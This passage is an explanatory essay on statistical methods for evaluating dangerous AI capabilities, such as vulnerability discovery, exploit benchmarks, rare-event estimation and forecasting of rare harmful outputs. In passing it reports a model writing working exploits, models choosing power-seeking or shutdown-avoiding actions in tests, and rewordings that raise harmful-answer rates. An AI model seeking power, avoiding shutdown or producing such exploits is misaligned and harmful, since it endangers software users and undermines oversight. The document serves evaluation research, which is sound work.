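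A second search might not find the same flaw. Each run looked at a different file, so the runs didn't have equal chances of finding it. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, another thousand runs would miss it 37% of the time. The actual chance depends on how often the model recognises the flaw when it looks at the right file. If it does so in nine out of ten runs, a second search that included the file would very probably succeed too. If it does so in only one out of twenty, the first search was lucky. Evaluators could estimate this rate by running the model many times on that file.

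Anthropic also had far more reports than reviewers could check. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the company had collected 23,019 possible flaws from 281 projects by late May 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. If the same share of the rest were real, the total would be about 20,900. But the reviewed reports probably weren't a random sample, and if Anthropic sent out the best ones first, the share of all the reports that are real is lower.

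The severity ratings are even less certain. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But independent scorers or the software's maintainers disagreed with the model on 14 of the 27 flaws that had received a public identifier, and the model had rated 13 of those 14 too high. Only one of the eight flaws it called critical kept that rating. Maintainers knew things that were hard to see in the source code, for example that an attacker would already need a privileged password or key.

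### Does finding the code count as part of the skill?

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of this work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, showed small models the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had described. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to recognise. One model worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it, but a third declared the code secure.

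Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around a model, which picks out promising code and checks the results. He also argues that cheap models can make up for lower ability by examining everything, and that many of them together would find more than a single brilliant model would if it had to guess where to look.

His critics replied that Fort had removed the hardest part of the job. A search succeeds only if several things go right:

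chance of a confirmed find = (chance of examining the right code) × (chance of recognising the flaw there) × (chance that the report survives checking)

Fort gave the models the right function, so his test measured how often they recognised the flaw, not how often they would have examined that function on their own. If a model always recognises a flaw when shown the right function but examines that function in only 2% of runs, it will find the flaw at most 2% of the time. Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Some of his prompts also contained hints, such as which kind of arithmetic behaviour to consider for the OpenBSD flaw.

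Examining everything raises the first factor but produces more false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed six models the FreeBSD function before and after the developers fixed it, running each model three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 functions with one real flaw would produce about 666 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code might be lower, since a repaired function still closely resembles a faulty one. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes on either version. Fort replies that false alarms are why a good system around the model matters.

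Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing helps. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each on the same two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in 2 of 8 runs with the whole file and in 8 of 8 with the function alone. If narrowing had no effect, a difference this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.007). With the whole file, no model gave a fully correct account of either flaw.

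A whole file is still much smaller than an operating system, so Semgrep's test left out part of the search. But a model that finds a flaw once in a hundred runs would miss it in all eight runs 92% of the time. Neither Fort's original tests nor Semgrep's gave a cheaper model close to the thousand runs that Mythos Preview had on OpenBSD.

Later results partly support Fort. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, AISLE built a system that narrowed the search automatically and used it to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw with cheaper models, but did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports progress on several of the flaws with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using a procedure that reviews code in pieces. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos Preview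 came 15th out of 17 configurations at finding known examples of one type of flaw, but Semgrep graded it by a different method from the others.

All these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. There is good evidence that small models can recognise simple flaws when something else locates the code, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD. Attackers can build good search systems too, so a danger evaluation may need to test a cheap model inside one.

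### Estimating what a search has missed

Evaluators can get some idea of how many flaws remain to be found by plotting the number of different flaws found against the number of runs. This discovery curve usually rises steeply at first, then flattens as more runs turn up flaws already found. A curve that is still rising after a thousand runs suggests that another thousand would find more. Discovery curves are uncommon for AI models. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) observes that existing lists of language-model errors give only the final number of types, not how that number grew.

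Software testers have borrowed a more precise method from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software and check for crashes. It compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are missing from the collection. If many species appear in the sample only once, there are probably many more to find.

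The Good-Turing estimate turns this idea into a number:

chance that the next run finds something new ≈ f1 / n

Here f1 is the number of things found exactly once, and n is the number of runs. The estimate works by treating each run as if it had come last. Its result would then have been new only if no other run had produced it, that is, if it appears exactly once in the sample. The share of such runs is f1/n.

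In symbols, if each run has probability p_i of finding flaw i, then after n runs the chance that the next run finds something new is, on average, the sum of p_i × (1 - p_i)^n over all flaws. The average value of f1/n is the sum of p_i × (1 - p_i)^(n - 1), which is very slightly higher.

For example, suppose evaluators run a model 100 times on one program, and each run reports at most one confirmed flaw. Sixty runs find nothing. The other 40 find 11 different flaws:

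- one flaw appears in 15 runs, another in 10 and a third in 5
- two flaws appear in 2 runs each
- six flaws appear in 1 run each

The Good-Turing estimate is 6/100, so the next run has about a 6% chance of finding a new flaw. If all 11 flaws had appeared several times, the estimate would have been zero.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of flaws. It also uses f2, the number found exactly twice:

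estimated total = number found + ((n - 1) / n) × f1² / (2 × f2)

The estimated total here is 11 + 0.99 × 36/4, or about 20 flaws, so roughly nine have not been found. The next run has about a 6% chance of finding one of them, which averages less than 1% per flaw.

Böhme's example is a week of fuzzing on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the program had each been exercised by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million, or about one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

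The time since the last discovery would have misled the tester at both 12 and 24 hours. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, so it seemed nearly finished. At 24 hours, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, even though new paths had become much rarer.

The estimate of the total was less accurate. At 12 hours, Chao1 implied about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate had come down to 5,408.

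The Good-Turing estimate can be far off with the number of runs usual for AI models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound that holds whatever the true probabilities are. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth after 1,000 runs and within 52 points after 100. Typical errors are smaller. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of runs, which puts the typical error below 10 points for 100 runs and below about 3.2 points for 1,000. An estimate of 6% from 100 runs is still very rough.

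If every run finds nothing, f1 is zero and so is the Good-Turing estimate, although 100 failures rule out only success rates above about 3%. Böhme avoids this problem by counting paths instead of crashes. A crash that nobody has seen must lie on a path that nobody has seen, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new crash. Evaluators could similarly count the different approaches that an AI model tries. If every run fails but nearly every one tries an approach that no other run tried, the search is far from complete.

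### Why the estimates are less reliable for AI models

These formulas assume that the chance of finding each flaw stays the same from run to run. Böhme notes that this isn't strictly true even for fuzzers, because many of them use earlier discoveries to choose new inputs. In his test, the share of code covered jumped from 70.5% to 83.3% between the 10th and 15th minutes, well above the forecast of 71.7%. Evaluators cause similar jumps when they improve a prompt or switch to a better scaffold partway through an evaluation.

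Anthropic's procedure violates the assumption more seriously. Because each run examined a different file, almost every flaw would turn up only once, however easy it was to find. The Good-Turing estimate would therefore be high even if the search had found everything. To use the method, the researchers would need repeated runs on the same files, which they designed the procedure to avoid.

A model may also miss a flaw because the file contains others. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave models files with different numbers of known flaws. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the flaws when each C file had one, but 62% when each had three. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 70% with one flaw to 15% with nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few. If a model usually stops after finding the two easiest flaws, repeated runs will keep reporting those two, and the estimate of how many remain will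 be too low. Once developers fix those two, the model may start to find others.

Evaluators also have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. The narrower their categories, the more reports will look unique and the higher the estimate will be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing categories to fit the purpose of the test. A developer might count a failure as new only if none of its existing fixes would have prevented it.

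Li and colleagues also address the temptation to check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good. Their method treats testing as a gamble. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the chance of seeing a new kind of failure has fallen below some threshold u. After each session, the stake is multiplied by

1 + λ × (u - Z)

where Z is 1 if the session produced a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With u = 10% and λ = 1, each session without a new failure raises the stake by a tenth, and each new failure cuts it by 90%. If the true chance is still above 10%, the gambler loses on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a stake of 20. The tester can therefore look after every session and stop once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least 32 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

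They tried this on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10% per session, which is a lot of testing for a fairly weak guarantee. The guarantee also gives trivial and disastrous types of failure equal weight.

The most serious limitation is that an estimate applies only to the search that produced it. Böhme stresses that a fuzzer's results can't cover inputs the fuzzer can't generate. FFmpeg, a video-processing library, is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. More runs of the same fuzzers might never have found it. Similarly, a flat discovery curve for one model and scaffold doesn't limit what a different model or new tool might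 find.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes three ways AISI searched a copy of its own cloud computing system for weaknesses, and the results depended heavily on the method. A coding agent asked to read the source code produced the most reports of serious problems, but many turned out to be minor or harmless. An autonomous agent working inside the system and a researcher directing a model by hand both found a five-step attack that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

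### Turning discoveries into a repeatable test

Once a search has found flaws, evaluators can use them as tasks in a fixed test. Anthropic did this with flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. After Mozilla fixed the flaws, Anthropic asked models to turn 50 of them into working exploits, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

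The number of tasks and attempts in this test is known, so other evaluators could repeat it with another model. But it measures only how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already found. Help Net Security reported that the test removed some of Firefox's defences and that nobody outside Anthropic had replicated it. The 250 attempts also involve only 50 flaws in one piece of software, though that can't explain a difference as large as 181 to 2.

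Anthropic also runs a test in which nobody knows how many serious flaws there are to find, but every model gets one run at each of the same roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never got beyond the third. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, a split of ten to none would happen about 0.2% of the time.

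Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) describe Anthropic's move from searches to exploit benchmarks in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. They then tested the model on three newer benchmarks. Academic groups led the development of two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and Anthropic developed the third, SCONE-bench, with the research programme MATS.

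ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 later scored zero, tests models on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine under conditions set in advance, which makes the test repeatable. Every model gets the vulnerable software, the developers' fix and the same scaffold, with a limit of 300 turns. A program checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. It replays each important step under several random memory layouts, so an exploit that works only by luck with one layout doesn't pass. Each model gets three attempts at every flaw in each of two versions of the test, one of which adds prompts to keep going or to finish in time.

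Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws when Cheng and colleagues combined both versions, which gave the model six attempts at each flaw. The Effective Altruism Forum essay reports 16 to 18 flaws for the separate versions, so the extra attempts noticeably raised the score.

The choice of score can magnify chance, as it does in SCONE-bench. This benchmark uses 12 recent thefts from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The score is the total amount of money a model can steal in simulation, counting the best of eight attempts at each contract. Mythos Preview scored $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, mostly because it was the only model to succeed on all 12 contracts. With so few contracts, one lucky success on a valuable contract could change the total by millions of dollars.

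A test made from known flaws may partly measure memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published explanations of them. An open search avoids this problem because the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about.

A fixed test can also miss discoveries that its designers didn't expect. ExploitGym tests models on 898 known flaws and gives them two hours to use each one to capture a hidden flag. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but the official score counts only 157 because the model captured the other 69 through a different flaw from the intended one.

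## Estimating success rates too low to observe directly

Even when evaluators know what behavior to look for, a model may produce it too rarely for it to appear in a test of ordinary size. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of including a success. If people make a million attempts after release, about 100 will succeed.

More runs would solve the problem, but they are expensive. If the success rate is one in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about a million to measure the rate to within roughly 10%. A full run of The Last Ones costs roughly $85, so 30,000 runs would cost about $2.5 million.

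Single answers take much less compute to generate, so researchers can sample enough of them to check directly how often rare ones occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they first took each model's most probable answer and then sampled 10,000 answers.

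| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable answer only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from grading errors. Another language model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But a single answer still reveals little about a model's safety, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the table's first column and differ by 10 points in the second.

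Researchers have two main ways to estimate success rates that are too low to observe directly. They can break a task into parts that the model completes more often, or they can measure how risky many different queries are and extrapolate to the riskiest ones.

### Breaking a task into milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods of the first kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues described and tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

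The milestone method divides a task into stages that the model must complete in a fixed order. With three milestones, the chance of completing the task is

p = p1 × p2 × p3

Here p1 is the chance of reaching the first milestone, p2 is the chance of reaching the second from the first, and p3 is the chance of reaching the third from the second. Evaluators estimate each separately. To estimate p2, they start every run from the first milestone, using either a human-written solution or the state left by an earlier run in which the model reached that milestone.

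Suppose the task is to steal data from a simulated network, and evaluators run each stage 100 times.

| Milestone | Successes in 100 runs | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Take control of a second machine | 5 | 5% |
| Obtain an administrator's account | 4 | 4% |
| Copy the protected data | 5 | 5% |

The estimate for the whole task is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05, or one in 10,000. In 100 runs of the whole task, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the other two.

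Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone method never has a higher variance than the same number of full runs, provided that the milestones really are necessary. For N runs, the variance as a share of p² is

full runs: (1/p - 1) / N

milestones: approximately the sum of (1/p_i - 1) / N over all milestones

In the example, these come to about 100 and 0.62. Their square roots give a typical error of ten times the true value with full runs and 80–90% of the true value with milestones (the approximation slightly understates the error). Evaluators would need more than 10,000 full runs to match the precision they get with milestones.

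The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If only five runs reach the first milestone, the 100 runs of the second stage must start from those five points, with about 20 runs from each. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs from the same starting point, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 100 runs provide about as much information as 34 independent runs.

### Letting an expert choose the next step

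The milestone method fails if the model never gets past one of the stages. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed the expert best-of-N method. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress.

The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. Choosing the i-th continuation counts as log2(i × (i + 1)) bits of information, which translates into a probability of 1 / (i × (i + 1)). The estimate for the whole task multiplies these over all k steps:

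p ≈ 1 / (i_1 × (i_1 + 1)) × ... × 1 / (i_k × (i_k + 1))

Suppose no run in the example gets past the third stage. An expert then guides the model through it in two steps, choosing the first continuation in step one and the third in step two. The estimated success rate for that stage is 1/2 × 1/12, or about 4%, and the estimate for the whole task is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.04, a little under one in 10,000.

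### Why both estimates come out too low

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks, such as debugging a program or solving a chain of puzzles, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, which should suit the milestone method. For each task they ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts at each milestone. For six of the tasks, the table shows the share of full attempts that ended in the right answer.

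| Task | Observed success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a simple program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Work out who gave no present | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of a gas | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

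The milestone estimate was below the observed rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the observed rate was outside the method's confidence interval. A couple of these misses were small enough to be due to chance, but ten errors in the same direction would be very unlikely if the method were unbiased.

The method did much better when Højmark and colleagues counted a full attempt as a success only if the model also submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Nine of the ten rates were inside the intervals under this stricter rule. On the gas problem, the rule lowered the observed success rate from 91% to 58%, close to the milestone estimate of 55.6%. The model had reached the right final answer without the expected intermediate ones in about a third of its attempts.

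The milestone method is biased because it estimates only the chance of succeeding by one particular route. If the model in the network example also stole the data without an administrator's account in three attempts out of 10,000, its true success rate would be four times the estimate. More runs would not fix this, because they would all follow the same route.

Alternative routes are common in cyber tasks. In ExploitGym, milestones based on the intended flaws would have missed the 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured through other flaws. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as tasks become more complex and open-ended.

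Expert best-of-N has a more basic flaw. Its formula halves the estimate at each stage, even if every continuation would work and the expert accepts the first. Halving eight times gives 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the method's estimate for the doubling task, an eight-stage task that the model almost always completed.

Højmark and colleagues say that a better conversion from bits to probabilities would not fully solve this problem. Adding trivial steps to an easy task raises its bit count without making it harder, so an easy task and a hard one can have the same count. The experiment also excluded expert-guided runs that failed. This should have raised the estimates, but they were still too low on every task.

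The test provides less evidence about very rare successes, because nine of the ten tasks had observed success rates of 25% or more. On the tenth, three of 100 runs succeeded, which is consistent with any true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The milestone estimate for that task was 0.1%, at least six times too low. A high milestone estimate is still a good reason for concern, since the true rate is probably higher, but a low one can't show that a model is safe.

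### Methods that count every route

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods from other sciences that deal with rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since applied that method to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

The method moves effort towards promising runs and uses weights to correct for this. Suppose evaluators start 100 runs, each with a weight of 1%, and pause them partway. Five look promising, so the evaluators make ten copies of each and give every copy a weight of 0.1%. They continue only ten of the other 95, chosen at random, and give each a weight of 9.5%. The weights still add up to 100%. If three of the copies succeed and nothing else does, the estimated success rate is 0.3%.

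Unlike a milestone, the sign of promise doesn't determine which successes count. If a run that looked hopeless succeeds by an unexpected route, its 9.5% still goes into the estimate. A poor signal therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't lower it on average. Liu and colleagues take their signal from the model's internal activity as it writes, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives on safety-related tasks.

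*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also uses stages, but defines them by how severe the outcome is. Its method, RARETRAP, starts with a random set of prompts and measures how extreme the model's answers are. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, say the top tenth, and generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme. It then repeats the process with a higher threshold. If two rounds each keep a tenth, and a fifth of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

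Eshra and colleagues mainly studied answers that run on far too long. Their stages can't exclude a valid route, because any answer longer than 10,000 tokens is also longer than 5,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate, and the method works on models that outsiders can only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To use it for a dangerous capability, evaluators would need a score that rises steadily towards success on every route, which is much harder to define for a network attack than for the length of an answer.

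A third approach corrects the weights in expert best-of-N. Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N is a form of importance sampling, in which researchers sample from a source that produces the rare event more often and then adjust for the difference. The correct weight for each result is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the source, but expert best-of-N uses 1 / (i × (i + 1)).

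Angell and colleagues use the correct ratio. They alter a model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, then sample answers from the altered version:

estimated p = average of h × (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give each of those answers. The estimate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the two models less alike, so a few answers with very large weights can dominate the average. The researchers search for a setting that balances these effects.

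They report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and that 500 answers are enough to measure a probability of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for the rarest cases. Their benchmark was 10,000 direct samples, which would include only about one success at that rate. A single success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.00025% to 0.056%. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't normally use it on the leading commercial models.

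### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

All these methods estimate how often a given set-up produces a result. After release, people will send many queries that no evaluator tried, and a few of those may be far riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mainly by Anthropic researchers, forecasts how risky the worst of these queries will be.

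One estimation method starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to the query shows a given behaviour. A test with one answer per query records only whether the behaviour occurred in that answer. Elicitation probabilities distinguish a query that would produce the behaviour once in a hundred answers from one that would produce it once in a billion.

The forecast takes four steps:

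1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = -log(-log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ. For the highest of 1,000 scores, S is 1/1,000, and for the tenth highest it is 10/1,000.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. This gives ψ = -(log n + b) / a, which converts back into a probability through p = exp(-exp(-ψ)).

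The score makes it possible to use a straight line. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three distribution types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, each one-point rise in the score divides the share of queries above it by the same factor, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues expected this type by analogy with the way language models improve during training. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

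Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the elicitation probability is one in a million for the tenth riskiest query and one in 10,000 for the riskiest, and that the eight queries ranked between them lie on the line joining those two points. The slope a is then about -5.7 and the intercept b is about -19.5.

| Number of queries | Score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
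| 1,000 (tested) | -2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | -1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | -1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | -1.00 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues make three kinds of forecast from the line. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

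aggregate risk = 1 - (1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2) × ... × (1 - p_n)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests measured whether models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training generated 100,000 queries. From these, Jones and colleagues drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used them to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

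The log-normal baseline, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries and extrapolates from the curve. The table converts the reported average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors, so 47 means that a typical forecast was 47 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
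| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 333 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large were small in absolute terms. Larger evaluation sets cut the typical error from a factor of about 100 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000.

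The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method, but even a perfect forecast would be below the actual worst query 63% of the time. This is because the forecast is the level that one query in n exceeds, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of n queries will exceed it. The line therefore clearly leans towards overestimating, which is the safer direction for a danger test.

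How much a tendency to overestimate or underestimate success rates should count for or against a method depends on the harm each mistake can do. Underestimates can hide a real danger, and overestimates can waste effort on a false alarm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a scoring rule for comparing methods that lets evaluators set how heavily to penalise each type of mistake.

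In their main tests, Jones and colleagues saved computation by calculating the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, instead of counting harmful answers. This is a weakness because a model could reveal the same information in many other words, so the true elicitation probabilities would be higher.

A smaller test, closer to the real question, sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that included the key word anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries, made from evaluation sets of up to 1,000, were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the evaluation would remain the worst. When every evaluation query succeeded less than half the time but a later one succeeded more than half the time, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. The errors were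 small partly because the probabilities in this test were higher. A forecast of 0.5, for example, can be too low by at most a factor of 2, since a probability can't exceed 1.

The method also worked on harmless-looking queries. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions describing its role. For single questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. For averages and similar measures over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

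### What the forecasts assume

The first assumption is that queries after release come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. In the tests this was true by design, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Real users word their queries differently. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimate from less than one in a billion to 0.15%. A forecast from one style of query may therefore be far too low for another.

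A developer can reduce this problem by using queries from a small trial release or from earlier models. OpenAI's deployment simulation tests models in conversations that resemble real use, but Eshra and colleagues note that the method can't measure very rare behaviours precisely. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts during a release as real queries come in.

The forecasts also assume that users don't adapt. An attacker who gets a partial answer can build on it, and one who finds a promising query can repeat it. In the example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1.7%, so someone who sent it about 180 times would have a 95% chance of success. The forecast of aggregate risk counts only one answer to each query, so it would understate the danger from such a person.

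The third weakness is that only a few points determine the line. Suppose the riskiest query in the example had an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, while the other nine stayed the same. Refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 14%. A single lucky or unlucky query can therefore change the forecast eightfold, and the method gives no margin of error to show this uncertainty. Averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets roughly halved the error for behaviour frequency on the logarithmic scale, but a developer that can run many sets could also combine them into a single larger set.

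Finally, the line has to stay straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the evaluation. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody can check this before release, and over that range even a slight bend in the line would greatly change the forecast.

Angell and colleagues extend this work by using their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. They used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. Each original request had 25 versions, so nearly all the original requests had versions in both sets. Keeping all versions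 of a request in the same set would have better shown how the method handles new requests.

### Long tasks

These newer methods have mostly dealt with single answers, while the most worrying cyber capabilities involve hundreds of actions. Applying Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to The Last Ones would mean measuring an elicitation probability for each of many prompts. At $85 a run, running 100 prompts 100 times each would cost $850,000, and most of the measured probabilities might still be zero.

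Angell and colleagues' formula for extending importance sampling to conversations multiplies the weights from every turn, so small variations build up quickly. If the weight at each turn varies independently by about 20% around its average, the product over 50 turns has a standard deviation of about 2.5 times its average. Over 300 turns, the limit in ExploitBench, the standard deviation rises to about 360 times the average, and the estimate would be useless without an enormous number of runs.

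Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this problem because every run comes from the original model. For a cyber range, evaluators would have to save the state of the whole simulated network partway through a run and start several copies from it. They would also need a measure of progress that works even on routes they haven't anticipated. The milestones AISI already records could serve as this measure. They would only guide where to add runs, so a model that skipped one could still count as a success.

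## Chance in trials with human participants

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help, which uplift trials measure directly. A cyber range, by contrast, tests a model on its own. A model might describe a laboratory procedure correctly, but a novice reading the description might misunderstand a step or lack the manual skill to carry it out.

The group without the model usually has internet access. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* set out the principle that evaluators should measure the risk from AI by how much it improves on existing resources. Anthropic likewise compares its models with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative.

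### One participant, one observation

A participant may send a model thousands of prompts over several weeks but contributes only one final result. That result depends partly on which answers the model happened to give and partly on who the participant is. For a graded score:

variance of one participant's score = variance between people + variance between repeated attempts by the same person

The variance of a group's average is the sum of the variance between people and the variance between one person's attempts, divided by the number of people in the group. Evaluators can't easily separate the two parts by having people repeat a task, because people learn from their first attempt and, unlike a model, can't be reset to their starting state.

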